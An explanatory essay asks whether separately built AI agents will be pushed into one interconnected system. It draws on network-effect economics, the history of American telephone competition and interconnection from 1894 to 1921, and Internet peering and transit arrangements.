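# Will separately built AI agents be pushed into one interconnected system?

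## What it means to connect AI agents, and why networks connect

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, services or other agents. Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and software that lets the model act. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which an agent plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the result and repeats the process. A program without this loop is not an agent under their definition.

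A café owner might give an agent the job of keeping coffee in stock. When stock runs low, the agent looks up suppliers and sends a roaster a request for twenty kilos. The roaster's own agent checks the warehouse, quotes a price, accepts the order and books a van, all without anyone at either firm typing anything. The two agents are *separately built*, meaning that different organisations made or run them and they answer to different owners. The owners have opposing interests on price, and neither can inspect or switch off the other's agent.

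Such dealings were still uncommon in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that most agents either did coding or research inside a single company or had narrow customer-service roles under strict limits. Even within one company, few people were designing agents to coordinate with each other. However, consumers' own agents had begun to use services that companies had built for people. Reid and colleagues expect much more contact across company boundaries as customers and suppliers deploy their own agents. Whether separately built agents will be linked, how tightly they will be linked, and who will control the links are separate questions.

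### What joins agents together

Interoperability is the technical ability of two systems to work together, whether or not they are connected. Interconnection is an actual link through which separately owned networks or agents exchange traffic or work. Mueller recounts in *Open Interconnection and the Economics of Networks* (1988) that in the 1960s and 1970s AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, declined to connect rival long-distance networks that were technically able to work with its own. The common protocols for AI agents likewise let a café's agent and a roaster's agent exchange orders, but do not oblige the roaster to accept any.

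Consolidation goes further because it puts networks that had several owners under one owner, through merger or purchase. If the roaster bought the café and took over its agent, the messages between the two agents might not change at all, but the conflict of interest would end and the café would lose its freedom to buy elsewhere.

Reid and colleagues define a link between agents broadly, as any channel through which one agent affects another, so a file that two agents both read and edit counts as much as a direct message. A failure that spreads from one system to the next along these links is called a cascading failure. For example, if the roaster's agent misplaces a decimal point and orders ten times too many raw beans, the importer's agent may then reserve a ship based on that order.

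Two agents that never exchange a message may still depend on the same supplier. Thousands of cafés might use agents that run on one company's model or cloud servers. An outage at that company would stop them all, and a flaw in the model could cause them all to make the same mistake at once. This is called a correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a cause, even if they aren't linked. Reid and colleagues point out that a workforce of independently minded employees has no equivalent, since a developer can run many copies of one agent and each copy carries the same flaw. Cutting the links between agents would not fix a shared fault, though it would stop a failure from cascading between them.

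Agents can also share a controller. In what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can change any agent's instructions or shut the whole system down. They contrast this with federated governance, in which several organisations agree on common rules, and with open environments, which have no central authority. But a company can have a lot of control without owning any of the agents. If most cafés and roasters deal through one online marketplace, the marketplace is a gatekeeper, a company that can decide whether others reach its users or services. It can stop an order from going through even if it built neither the buyer's agent nor the seller's.

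### Loose and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow supplied the standard terms for how closely the parts of a system are connected. His 1984 book, quoted in HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal*, says tight coupling means "no slack or buffer or give between two items". *Normal Accidents*, a summary from AHRQ, the American government's health-care research agency, emphasizes that a tightly coupled process, once begun, must finish within a certain period. For AI agents, the practical test of tight coupling is whether trouble in one part reaches another before anyone can step in.

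Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists the signs of a tightly coupled system: delays are impossible, steps must come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and the only spare capacity is what designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, reorder the steps or improvise a substitute. A dam is tightly coupled because the failure of one component brings down others. In a university, which is loosely coupled, somebody else can take the class if a teacher is absent.

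The coffee order could be set up loosely or tightly. In the loose version, the café has a week's beans in the cupboard, the owner approves any order above a set sum, and three other roasters would do just as well. In the tight version, the café holds no stock, its agent may buy only from one roaster, and payment leaves the account the moment the roaster's agent accepts. The agents could exchange identical messages in both versions. The speed of agents does push towards the tight version. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure among agents can spread faster than a human can intervene, and that supervision designed for a human pace becomes overwhelmed.

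Perrow distinguished coupling from complexity, by which he meant the chance that small failures will interact in ways nobody foresaw. Under his theory of "normal accidents", systems that are both tightly coupled and complex will sooner or later have serious accidents, however hard people try to prevent them. Tightly coupled systems need central decisions, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole, but complex systems need local decisions, because only the people close to a small failure can understand it. Perrow found no clear way to meet both needs short of costly redesign. The problem is harder for separately built agents, because they have no central authority. If the agents become very tightly coupled, their owners will have a reason to give someone the power to halt traffic for all of them, and whoever held that power would be a controller.

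Perrow thought that he and others had overestimated how tightly the world is coupled. When the year 2000 arrived, many computers that could not handle the new date failed, including cash machines, credit card systems and equipment in power plants, but the failures did not spread. The episode is weaker evidence than it looks, because years of repair work had removed many faults in advance and people everywhere were watching for trouble. Perrow still took it to suggest that a system may be tightly coupled inside and only loosely coupled to its neighbours. The same arrangement may be possible for AI agents.

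### Why networks connect, and why a large one may refuse

The pressure to connect comes from network effects, the gains to each user of a network when others join it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) uses the telephone as a simple example, since a subscriber's telephone is worth more when more households and businesses have one. The effect can also be indirect, as when a popular computer attracts more software, which benefits the computer's buyers. Agents could produce both kinds. Each roaster that the café's agent can reach makes that agent more useful, and a platform with many agents will draw more firms to offer services there.

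A small example shows what this does to the owners of networks. One network has 70 users and another has 30, with no link between them. Each user values every reachable user at 1. (To keep the figures round, users count themselves.)

| | Large network, 70 users | Small network, 30 users |
|---|---|---|
| Total value to users, unconnected | 70 × 70 = 4,900 | 30 × 30 = 900 |
| Total value to users, linked | 70 × 100 = 7,000 | 30 × 100 = 3,000 |
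| Gain from the link | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Users a newcomer can reach, unconnected | 70 | 30 |
| Users a newcomer can reach, linked | 100 | 100 |

The link raises the combined value from 5,800 to 10,000. The two groups of users gain the same amount, because seventy people get 30 new contacts each and thirty people get 70 each. On value alone, the owner of the large network should want the link as much as the owner of the small one.

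The difference lies in the last two rows. Before the link, a newcomer gets 40 more from the large network than from the small one, so the large network's owner can charge up to 40 more and still win the customer. After the link, both networks offer a reach of 100, so that premium disappears. The large network's users are better off by 2,100, but its owner may not be able to collect much of that gain because the rival's product is now equally good. The small network's owner has no such premium to lose, because that network started 40 behind.

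Katz and Shapiro generalize this. In their model a customer will pay *r* + *v*(*y*), where *r* is the basic service's worth to that customer and *v*(*y*) is the value added by a network expected to have *y* users. Two unconnected rivals can both make sales only if price minus *v*(*y*) is the same for each, so the price gap must equal *v*(70) − *v*(30), which is 40 in the example. Full compatibility gives both the same *y*, so the gap closes. They conclude that firms with large networks or good reputations will tend to oppose compatibility, even where it would benefit society. Firms with small networks will tend to favour it, sometimes even where it costs more than it is worth. Economists later extended this reasoning to the quality of the connections that rival Internet carriers choose to offer each other.

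Engineers Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly had noticed the same reluctance. In a 2006 magazine article, excerpted on a blog by glinden (2006), they observed that only companies of roughly equal size are eager to interconnect, and that the larger party usually asks for compensation. They took this as evidence against Metcalfe's Law, the rule used in the table, which says that a network's value grows with the square of its users. They proposed instead that the value of a network with *n* users grows as *n* log *n*, because each further contact adds less than the one before. Under this rule, with natural logarithms, the large network gains about 25 and the small one about 36. Unequal gains explain part of the reluctance, but the table shows that an owner may refuse to connect even when the gains are equal, if the other network belongs to a competitor.

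Refusing to connect can be profitable for the larger network, because a lead tends to grow. Suppose twenty newcomers arrive while the networks are still unconnected and charge the same price. All twenty choose the larger one, which now has 90 users to the other's 30, so its lead when the next newcomer arrives is 60 users instead of 40. Economists call this tipping, and expectations alone can start it. Katz and Shapiro showed that if customers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will in fact dominate. Such a market can therefore end in several ways, and the best network may not win. *Compatibility and Market Structure for Network Goods* likewise finds very unequal sales and profits among firms with no inherent difference in their production technology.

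Users can multi-home, which means belonging to two or more unconnected networks at once in order to reach the users of each. IPdigIT's *An introduction to the economics of platform competition* (2020) quotes Jullien and Sand-Zantman, who explain that several networks may then last side by side, provided that some users can join both and that costs and tastes allow it. The example shows how much the outcome depends on these conditions. Suppose a second membership costs 50. Members of the small network gain 70 by joining the large one as well, so all thirty do. Members of the large network would gain at most 30 by joining the small one, so none of them does. Multi-homing by one side only has then helped the market to tip, because the large network now reaches everybody and any of the thirty can drop the small one without losing a contact.

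Mueller made the related point that double subscription to telephone networks can never become universal, because if everyone belonged to both networks, each person could cancel one and still reach everyone. Two unconnected networks survive only while each has some users the other lacks. A second membership may be much less of a burden for a software agent than a second telephone was for a person, which makes multi-homing a more serious prospect for agents.

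### Where the example misleads

Users do not value all contacts equally. Katz and Shapiro assume that customers regard two networks of the same size as perfect substitutes. Mueller objected that, for telephones, this leaves out what matters most, who can reach whom. Two networks with 50 subscribers each are different products if they serve different towns. If the only good coffee roaster is on the small network, a café's agent gains nothing from 70 agents on the larger network that sell airline tickets. So a small network with the right members can have bargaining power. Mueller argued from telephone history that a larger company will sometimes connect voluntarily, when refusal would shut it out of places it does not serve or help its small rivals to combine.

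The number of participants may matter even less when the participants are agents. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that agents can fill an empty network at almost no cost. On that view, an owner's lead is safe only if the participants who matter are both hard to simulate and hard to lure away. Seventy real roasters with beans to sell are still an asset, but seventy agents that somebody started this morning are not. The argument seems right, though it weakens only the advantage of sheer numbers, not the advantage of having scarce participants.

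The table also counts only the benefits of a link, not the risks. Suppose linking creates some chance of a failure that wipes out everything both networks are worth. The large network's users come out ahead on average only if that chance is below 30 per cent, since 70 per cent of 7,000 is the 4,900 they had before. For the small network's users the limit is 70 per cent. Real losses are seldom total, but the asymmetry does not depend on that. People who already have a valuable network risk more by connecting it, so an owner who refuses on safety grounds may be sincere, but may also be protecting a premium of 40, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which.

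### Three possible outcomes

Separate networks may persist, with users who multi-home, meaning they join more than one. The café's agent would then hold accounts on several platforms that do not exchange traffic, and its owner would bear the cost of the duplication. A failure could not pass directly from one platform to another, though it might still pass through an agent that belongs to both. Some separation of this kind is normal. *When Are Two Networks Better than One?* describes fragmentation in the Internet's physical architecture, addresses and protocols, and argues that real networks have often been left partly fragmented by choice.

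Alternatively, the networks connect but keep separate owners. A user who joins one network can then reach the users of all the others, and disputes shift to who pays for the connection, what traffic it may carry, and who may cut it off. Mueller doubted that competition lasts long between connected networks. He argued that once networks connect, their owners no longer need to build in each other's territory and tend to divide the market.

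Networks can also be joined when one owner ends up with all of them, by purchase or because the market has tipped. In the example, this gives a reach of 100 and a total value of 10,000, the same as a link between two owners. Network effects are a reason to expect joining, but they don't determine whether many owners will agree to connect or one will absorb the rest. Nor do they determine how tightly the parts are coupled, since a single owner can keep the parts of a system well separated, and a hundred independent owners can tie theirs together so tightly that none of them has time to act.

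## American telephone companies, 1894 to 1921

Bell, the company that became AT&T, controlled the telephone business through its patents until January 1894, when the patent on the telephone receiver expired. Thousands of other companies, known as the independents, then entered the business. In the early 1900s, more than half of American cities with over 5,000 people had two telephone companies whose customers could not call each other. A Bell subscriber in Cleveland or Los Angeles might be unable to call a shop across the street because the shop used the other company.

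People at the time called this dual service, meaning competing, unconnected exchanges in the same town. (An exchange is the office where operators or machines join one caller's line to another's.) Mueller (1997), in *Universal Service*, assembled figures on its growth:

| Year | Telephones on Bell's network | Telephones on unconnected independent networks | Cities over 5,000 people with dual service |
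|---|---|---|---|
| 1894 | 266,000 | 15,000 | 2% |
| 1897 | 415,000 | 100,000 | 23% |
| 1902 | 1.40 million | 0.97 million | 55% |
| 1904 | 2.40 million | 1.35 million | 60% |
| 1907 | 3.96 million | 2.28 million | 57% |

The figures for the independents in 1894 and 1897 are estimates. *The Telephone War* (Mueller 1989) puts the independents' peak share at roughly half of all telephones. The last row gives them only 37 per cent because it excludes from their share some 830,000 telephones that they owned but that had joined Bell's network by the end of 1907.

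Bell modelled its network on the telegraph and concentrated on businesses in large cities, which left much of the market open to independent companies. In 1895 the 346 largest cities held 27 per cent of the population and 83 per cent of Bell's subscribers. The independents did best in smaller towns, where they ran cheap lines to the surrounding farms and villages, and then expanded into the cities where their customers traded. They had linked all the principal towns around Buffalo by 1896, five years before the city had an independent exchange.

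### Why both sides refused to connect

Some independents asked Bell for a link. In 1894 the manager of a small exchange in Mt. Sterling, Kentucky, offered to build a line to the nearest Bell exchange. Bell's head office refused all such requests. An independent in Waukesha, Wisconsin, connected without permission. It took out an ordinary subscription to Bell's long-distance service and plugged the line into its own switchboard, so that all its customers could use it. (Telephone users won the right to attach their own equipment only decades later.) Bell threatened to cut off the line, the independent got an injunction, and Bell ended the dispute by buying the company.

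Mueller argues that subscribers are not interchangeable, so every possible connection between two of them is a separate product. Unconnected networks therefore compete over whom a subscriber can reach as well as over price, which he calls access competition. In his account, a company's main asset is its list of subscribers, and companies refused to connect because a link would let competitors use that list.

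In 1907, J. W. Gleed, who represented a Bell company, gave the Missouri legislature a numerical example of how forced interconnection would benefit an independent company. Suppose the independent has 1,001 subscribers, so that each can call 1,000 others, and Bell's exchange offers access to 6,000 people. If the law forces the two to connect, the independent can sell access to 7,000 people, seven times as many as before, at no expense to itself.

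The independent telephone companies objected to interconnection, as Bell did, even though their networks were smaller. In 1896 an independent in Norwalk, Ohio, sued for a connection with Bell. According to a Bell agent working undercover, delegates at the next meeting of the Ohio independents attacked the company's representative one after another and begged him to withdraw the suit. They were afraid that he would win, because a ruling that opened Bell's lines would have opened theirs too. Independents had exchanges in 75 small Ohio towns, while Bell had only 31 in towns of under 10,000 people. Katz and Shapiro's model, in which small networks tend to favour compatibility, does not fit Ohio well, because the independents were larger in the places their customers wanted to call and expected to win the competition with Bell.

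The law let both Bell and the independent companies refuse to connect with each other. A common carrier such as a railway had to serve the public without discrimination, but the US Supreme Court held in 1886 that carriers did not owe the same duty to other carriers. Courts applied this distinction to telegraph and telephone companies. Bell's lawyers also argued that forcing Bell to connect would take its private property, by which they meant both its wires and access to its subscribers.

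### Subscribers with two telephones

Anyone who wanted to reach everybody had to pay for two telephones, an early case of multi-homing, and about 13 per cent of users did. In 1910, a lawyer for the independent company in Louisville, Kentucky, analysed the city's whole subscriber list and found that 2,923 of 16,263 subscribers, or 18 per cent, had both services. The rate was 86 per cent among banks, 53 per cent among druggists, 25 per cent among grocers and 9 per cent among households.

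Because some businesses subscribed to both Bell and the independent company, a Louisville household with either telephone could reach 27 of the 29 banks on the list. The choice of company mattered more for reaching grocers. The independent's customers could reach 648 of the 710 grocers with telephones, while Bell's customers could reach only 244.

Double subscribers, who paid for both telephone services, also helped to keep the smaller network in business, but their support was fragile. In Philadelphia in 1907, Bell had 95,000 subscribers and the independent company had 15,000, 65 per cent of whom also had Bell. A smaller company like this depended on its "exclusives", the customers who could be reached only through its network. It could keep finding them as long as many people were getting their first telephone. When growth slowed, new subscribers chose the larger network, and businesses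 that paid for both had less and less reason to keep the smaller one.

### Did refusing to connect build the network faster?

Mueller claims that the lack of interconnection pushed telephone companies to expand. People are reluctant to leave a network that their contacts use, so an unconnected company gains most by reaching new people first and keeping subscriptions cheap. It also has a reason to connect with networks that do not compete with it, since this is the quickest way to increase the number of people its subscribers can call. If Bell had given the Mt. Sterling exchange a link, the exchange would not have needed to build a competing line to Lexington, the nearest large town.

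Bell's behaviour fits this account. Between 1894 and 1907 its local companies opened about 3,500 exchanges in places with fewer than 10,000 people, three times as many exchanges as they had opened in the previous seventeen years. One of these companies offered farmers who built their own lines a connection for $2 a year. A Bell representative in the Southwest admitted in 1909 that the company had built exchanges and lines it "ought not to have constructed" except to make its service more valuable than its competitor's. That year AT&T found 11.2 telephones per 100 people in 27 cities with competing exchanges, and 8.2 per 100 in 12 cities without them.

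The comparison between cities is better evidence for the effect of competition than for the effect of refusing to connect. AT&T's comptroller attributed part of the difference to lower prices, and connected companies might have cut their prices too. Separating the two effects would require cities where connected companies competed, and the United States had hardly any. The remark from the Southwest is better evidence that refusing to connect mattered, because it gives reach itself as the motive.

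In *Whither Unregulated Access Competition?* (1997), a review of Mueller's book, Miller accepts that competition pushed Bell to expand. But he stresses that the market then had plenty of room to grow, and he doubts that a newcomer to local service in 1997 could build a customer base without connecting to the existing network. Mueller concedes that access competition is difficult, perhaps impossible, to start once an established network reaches nearly everyone. By the same reasoning, refusing to connect could make agent platforms expand faster while most firms have yet to join one, but could keep new platforms out once most have joined.

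### Vail's "universal service"

Bell's most effective tactic against the independents was to connect some of them and refuse others. Until 1901 its official policy was to refuse every independent, even where Bell had no exchange, so its own customers could not call thousands of small towns. It then began to connect independents that did not compete with it, provided they used Bell's telephones and only Bell's long-distance lines. Theodore Vail, who became president of AT&T in 1907, dropped the requirement to use Bell's telephones and pressed Bell's local companies to sign up more independents. The number of independent telephones on Bell's network rose from 0.30 million at the start of 1907 to 1.19 million two years later. By 1914, Bell had connected 89 per cent of the independent telephones that did not compete with it locally.

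Each exchange that joined Bell's system gave its customers access to Bell's long-distance lines, but the independents competing with Bell lost their exclusive hold on an exchange they needed for the regional networks they were trying to build. The United States Telephone Company of Ohio had tried to bind its partners with 99-year exclusive contracts. In 1909 an Ohio court struck the contracts down as monopolistic, which freed the partners to connect with Bell as well. The ruling was meant to open up competition, but it helped Bell, the dominant company, because only the contracts had held the smaller networks together.

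Vail introduced the policy's slogan, "One System, One Policy, Universal Service", in AT&T's annual report for 1907. He argued that a telephone's value increases with its connections, that a good national service needs central control, and that two exchanges with different subscribers can never be true substitutes. He was willing to accept government regulation of prices and service in return for a monopoly.

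According to Mueller, Vail used "universal service" to mean that everyone with a telephone could reach everyone else, not that every home would have one. Miller is not persuaded, and quotes the inventor Alexander Graham Bell, who credited Vail with bringing the telephone "into every home". The quotation is weak evidence of what Vail meant in 1907, because it is a tribute to his achievements, printed in a 1921 biography. Vail was also arguing against competitors who charged less than the Bell company and had done more to reach unserved places, so promising cheap telephones for all would have been an odd way to attack them.

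### Two networks at 5 dollars or one at 6

Merging telephone networks could help users even though it raised the cost of service. Each new subscriber added to the number of possible connections that a switchboard had to provide for, and large exchanges cost more per customer to run than small ones. In Mueller's example, two unconnected networks each serve half a town and charge 5 dollars a month, so someone who wants to reach everyone pays 10 dollars. After a merger, the larger exchange costs 20 per cent more per subscriber and the price rises to 6 dollars, but anyone who had paid for both networks saves 4 dollars a month.

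| Subscriber | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had both services | $10 for the whole town | $6 for the whole town | Saves $4 |
| Had one, and values the other half of the town at more than $1 | $5 for half the town | $6 for the whole town | Gains |
| Had one, and values the other half at less than $1 | $5 for half the town | $6 for the whole town | Loses |
| Firm that needs six lines and had split them between the two | $30 for the whole town | $36 for the whole town | Pays $6 more |

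Whether the merger lowers the town's total bill depends on how many subscribers have both services. Suppose the town has 100 subscribers and 18 percent have both, as in Louisville. The merger saves those 18 a total of 72 dollars a month and costs the other 82 an extra dollar each, so the total bill rises by 10 dollars. It would fall only if more than 20 subscribers had both.

The merger could still be worthwhile, because if the 82 had been split evenly between the two networks, each can now call 41 more people. If each valued those 41 new contacts together at 50 cents a month, the town would be 31 dollars a month better off, but 82 of its 100 subscribers would be worse off. The example also assumes that the merged company charges no more than its costs, which a monopoly has little reason to do.

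Linking two separate companies could have given users the same reach. From 1907 to 1913, 26 states passed laws that let regulators order such links, though regulators seldom used them to connect rival exchanges in the same city. In La Crosse, Wisconsin, they connected only the long-distance lines. Bell's 1,400 local subscribers there no longer needed a Bell telephone to make long-distance calls. Over the next four years they moved to the independent company, which had 4,200 subscribers, and Bell's exchange closed. In Janesville, Wisconsin, the order covered local calls too, and the companies' market shares stabilised, although they later merged anyway. Two towns are limited evidence, but the difference makes sense, because only a local link removes the reason to prefer the company with more local subscribers.

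### The Kingsbury Commitment

Bell was also buying up competitors, and in 1912 the federal government brought an antitrust case against it in the Pacific Northwest. On 19 December 1913, in a letter from vice-president Nathan Kingsbury to the Attorney General, AT&T offered to give up control of the telegraph company Western Union, stop acquiring competing independents, and open its long-distance lines to independent exchanges. Mueller shows from the terms of this Kingsbury Commitment that it neither ended dual service nor began universal interconnection, though historians have often credited it with both.

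The offer of a connection applied only to exchanges more than fifty miles apart, and about 95 per cent of calls covered less than that. An independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay Bell's regular charge plus a ten-cent surcharge on every call, two to three times the surcharge state regulators usually set. Bell would carry the call the rest of the way, so independent long-distance companies got none of this traffic. An independent's customers could call Bell customers, but Bell customers could not call them.

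Mueller found no evidence that any sizeable independent used the offer. The number of independent telephones connected to Bell grew by 8 per cent from 1912 to 1913, by 4 per cent from 1914 to 1915, and by 3 per cent the following year. Burt Hubbell, who ran the independent company in Buffalo, asked about a link in October 1914 and learned that AT&T would not make access mutual.

The ban on acquisitions had more effect. It suspended hundreds of negotiations, and dual service survived in 1,864 communities, 13 per cent of those with exchanges. In 1,234 of these, Bell competed with an independent. In the other 630, an independent connected to Bell competed with one that was not. But the ban did not stop subscribers from gradually moving to the larger exchange, and the Attorney General's office soon let companies know that it would not object to a popular merger if they swapped territories so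 that each side kept about as many telephones as before.

### How Buffalo got one telephone system

Hubbell's Federal Telephone Company had a stake in 35 exchanges in western New York. Bell was nearly three times as large as the independent in Buffalo, about the same size in Rochester, and smaller in Jamestown. In 1916 Hubbell told the Attorney General that subscribers were gravitating to whichever exchange was larger. His company kept losing subscribers in Buffalo even though he had advertised lower rates and local control and had installed fast automatic switching there, while the independent's share in Jamestown was growing.

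Each company was gaining where it was already ahead, which is some of the best evidence for tipping in the telephone story. One company's better service or greater wealth therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Hubbell was asking for permission to merge, which gave him a reason to describe the trend as beyond his control, but he had been one of the country's strongest supporters of telephone competition. The trend was also cutting towns off from each other, since Buffalo was becoming a Bell city and Jamestown an independent one.

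Under the plan, Bell took the Buffalo area and the independents took Rochester and Jamestown. Bell insisted that a majority of telephone users approve, by petition or local vote, before the companies asked the Attorney General to waive the Kingsbury ban. The Buffalo Chamber of Commerce investigated the merger and supported it, but its estimate of what users would pay came almost entirely from Bell's local company.

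Under the new rates, about 1,000 large businesses faced steep increases, and one of them, the Postal Telegraph-Cable Company, complained that its payments would triple. Households that shared a line with three others had paid 24 dollars a year for unlimited calls, but the same price now covered only 600 calls. If each household on the line made one call a day, the extra charges came to about 33 dollars a year. Mid-sized businesses that had been paying for one line from each company probably benefited. Dual service had burdened them most, and the Chamber gave their need for "general inter-communication" as its leading reason for the merger.

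### Predation, drift and political choice

Other scholars put more weight on predation, in which a company accepts losses to drive out competitors so that it can charge more later. They include David Gabel, and David Weiman and Richard Levin, who published a study of Southern Bell in 1994 under the title *Preying for Monopoly?*

Mueller's own account contains a good deal of evidence that Bell tried to drive out the independent telephone companies. Where an independent had taken many of its subscribers, Bell sometimes cut its price to a dollar a month or gave the service away. It lobbied cities not to admit competitors and spread stories to frighten off their customers and investors. In 1909 it cut long-distance rates in parts of Ohio after one of its managers worked out that this would hurt an independent, the United States Telephone Company, more than Bell. Bell's local company then carried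 53 per cent more traffic but took in 12 per cent less revenue, and the head of the United States Telephone Company moved to sell.

Mueller replies that cuts in local rates mostly failed, because the independents had lower costs. AT&T's president wrote in 1902 that such cuts had rarely if ever succeeded, and the independents went on growing for years. Mueller's argument is more convincing for the Midwest than for the South, where competition declined after 1898. One Bell company there, Cumberland, took over six competing systems and twenty other exchanges between January 1900 and April 1901. Mueller blames the southern independents' cheap construction and unrealistically low rates. But a company struggling against a better-financed rival might well build cheaply and charge too little, so the bankruptcies alone are not enough to decide between the two explanations. Mueller also relies mainly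 on AT&T's own archive. Its internal letters are good evidence of what Bell's managers believed would work, but they give only Bell's side. He acknowledges in *The Telephone War* that an AT&T fellowship supported the research.

Predation helps to explain why Bell rather than the independents won in many places. It does not explain Jamestown, or Fort Wayne, Indiana, where an independent kept nearly all the local subscribers even after Bell had connected many of the surrounding towns. The drift of subscribers, a market pressure that no company controlled, explains those cases well. But it explains only why a town with two unconnected exchanges tended to end up with one, not why the two were still unconnected in 1916.

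Companies, and later governments as well, chose mergers over links between rival telephone systems. In 1910 B. E. Sunny, the head of Bell's Chicago company, proposed linking Bell to independents in several Midwestern cities. Bell's national management refused because it feared that links would help rival systems survive and reduce the pressure to merge. Antitrust law allowed officials to block mergers, and many states could order links instead. But links required hostile companies to coordinate their operators, and state supreme courts disagreed about whether a forced link confiscated property. In Los Angeles, linking the two systems was the most popular remedy when the debate began around 1910, but the systems eventually merged. Regulators, city councils and voters there and elsewhere mostly came to prefer a single regulated company.

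Congress endorsed that preference in the Willis-Graham Act of 1921, which ended the Kingsbury restrictions on buyouts. By then Bell and the independents had already unified service in many large cities, including Kansas City, Los Angeles and Memphis. The last dual service ended in 1924.

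## Internet backbones and the choice to connect

Thousands of companies, universities and governments own the networks that make up the Internet, and a customer of almost any of them can reach the customers of the rest. American telephone users gained this reach mostly because telephone companies merged, whereas the Internet's networks kept their separate owners, who agreed to connect largely without a legal duty. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2000 *Complaint* against two of the biggest owners described these agreements as "voluntary and consensual in nature". BEREC (2017), the body of European telecoms regulators, concluded that the market had adapted to new business models and patterns of demand without needing regulation.

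Governments still did much to bring this about. The Internet began as an American government project linking military and university sites. Until April 1995 the National Science Foundation, a federal research agency, ran its backbone, the long-distance network that joined the regional ones. The agency also designated the first public exchange points, where private networks could connect after it withdrew. Robinson (1999), a Justice Department official, recalls in the speech *Network Effects in Telecommunications Mergers* that most networks had agreements with each other when privatisation began.

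The networks were therefore already connected when the rivalry began. A telephone company in 1896 could sell a service that reached only one town and the farms around it, but an Internet provider a century later could not. The European Commission observed in its *Commission Decision of 8 July 1998* that a new provider's customers would immediately expect to reach everyone on the Internet, so no provider could build up its reach gradually. The Internet is good evidence that rivals will maintain links that customers already rely on, but weaker evidence that they would have created those links unaided.

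### What the shared protocol did

Networks on the Internet exchange data under a common set of rules called TCP/IP. The sender's computer breaks a message into packets, each carrying the address of its destination. Machines called routers read the address and pass each packet on, and the receiving computer puts the message back together. A network may use other rules internally, but it must use TCP/IP to exchange data with other networks.

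This made the networks interoperable but did not oblige any of them to accept another's traffic. At most public exchange points, two companies with equipment in the same building still had to negotiate before exchanging traffic. Crémer, Rey and Tirole (1999) remark in *Connectivity in the Commercial Internet* that the standard would not have mattered without the physical links and the contracts that let people use them.

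### Peering and transit

Most of those contracts follow one of two models. Under a peering contract, two networks exchange traffic between their customers without payment. If network A peers with B, and B peers with C, A cannot use B to reach C, because B would then be carrying traffic for two networks that pay it nothing. Under a transit contract, a network pays a larger one to carry its traffic to and from the whole Internet. The larger network treats that traffic as its own and passes it across its peering links.

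Each network in a peering agreement pays for its own equipment and usually half of the connecting line. But two networks of similar size benefit each other about equally, and they save the cost of measuring traffic and billing for it. The balance of traffic matters because incoming traffic is a burden. A telephone company that received more calls than it sent traditionally earned money from the difference, whereas a peering network that receives more traffic than it sends has more to carry and isn't paid for it.

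A small network that asks a large one for peering has little bargaining power, because its own customers would gain access to thousands of sites while the large network's customers might gain access to a few hundred. The large network can refuse and offer to sell it transit instead. By the late 1990s this had produced a hierarchy in which a few top backbones peered with each other and bought transit from nobody, while the networks below them paid for some or all of their reach. A backbone stayed at the top only as long as all the other top backbones kept peering with it.

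Most peering has been informal. Packet Clearing House (2011), an organisation that supports exchange points, surveyed 142,210 peering agreements and found that operators had put only 698 of them, or 0.49 per cent, into written contracts. The rest were "handshake" agreements on commonly understood terms, such as exchanging only customers' routes and taking care to prevent abuse. Both sides had the same terms in 99.73 per cent of all the agreements.

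These figures count each agreement equally, however much traffic it carries. Bill Woodcock (2014), who wrote the survey, told other network operators that it measured norms rather than size. A link between Netflix and the telecoms company Verizon would be one agreement, or 0.0007 per cent of the total. *Interconnection agreements at scale* (Hannigan and Snijders, 2017) calls it a myth that all interconnection rests on handshake agreements, because a handshake does not protect critical business interests. According to the Justice Department, WorldCom and Sprint, which ran two of the largest backbones, made their peers sign strict secrecy agreements that covered even the existence of a link. If AI agents follow the same pattern, there may be a great many informal links, while lawyers negotiate the few that carry most of the work.

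### What a poor link does to networks of 70 and 30

Crémer and colleagues extended Katz and Shapiro's model of compatibility to links of any quality, since a link between backbones can be slow or congested without being cut. In the extended model, a network's value to a user is proportional to its own size plus the rival's size multiplied by the quality of the link, which runs from 0 to 1. For the networks of 70 and 30 users, the values are:

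| Quality of the link | Large network | Small network | Large network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 + 30 = 100 | 30 + 70 = 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 70 + 15 = 85 | 30 + 35 = 65 | 20 |
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 40 |

A worse link affects the large network's owner in two opposing ways. Both networks become less useful, so fewer new customers join either of them. But the small network becomes less useful by a larger amount, so the large one can win a bigger share of those who do join. The small network's owner is hurt by both effects and, if links cost nothing, always wants a perfect one. Since a link needs cooperation at both ends, the owner who wants the lower quality decides how good it will be.

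Illustrative figures show that, in the model, the large owner may choose either to connect or not. Suppose contracts tie the existing 100 users to their networks, and there are 100 potential new customers. The value these customers place on basic service is spread evenly from 0 to 100 dollars. Each user a customer can reach adds 25 cents to that value, and each new customer costs 50 dollars to serve. Each owner decides how many new customers to make room for, and prices adjust until those places are filled.

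| | Perfect link | No link |
|---|---|---|
| New customers, large network | 33 | 35 |
| New customers, small network | 33 | 15 |
| Price, large network | $75 | $76.25 |
| Price, small network | $75 | $61.25 |
| Profit on new customers, large network | $833 | $919 |
| Profit on new customers, small network | $833 | $169 |

Cutting the link shrinks the market from 67 new customers to 50, but the large network's profit still rises by 10 per cent. If the networks had started at 60 and 40, the larger one would have earned only 675 dollars without a link, so its owner would have kept the link. With these figures, refusing to connect raises profit only for a network that starts with more than two-thirds of the users. That threshold falls if users care more about reach, and rises if there are more existing users to reach across the link.

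With a half-quality link, the large network would earn 814 dollars, less than with a perfect link or no link. When good links cost nothing, its owner always prefers either a perfect link or none. Crémer and colleagues find that the link improves if the small network can offer to pay for better quality. But the quality the two networks agree on still falls as the gap in size grows.

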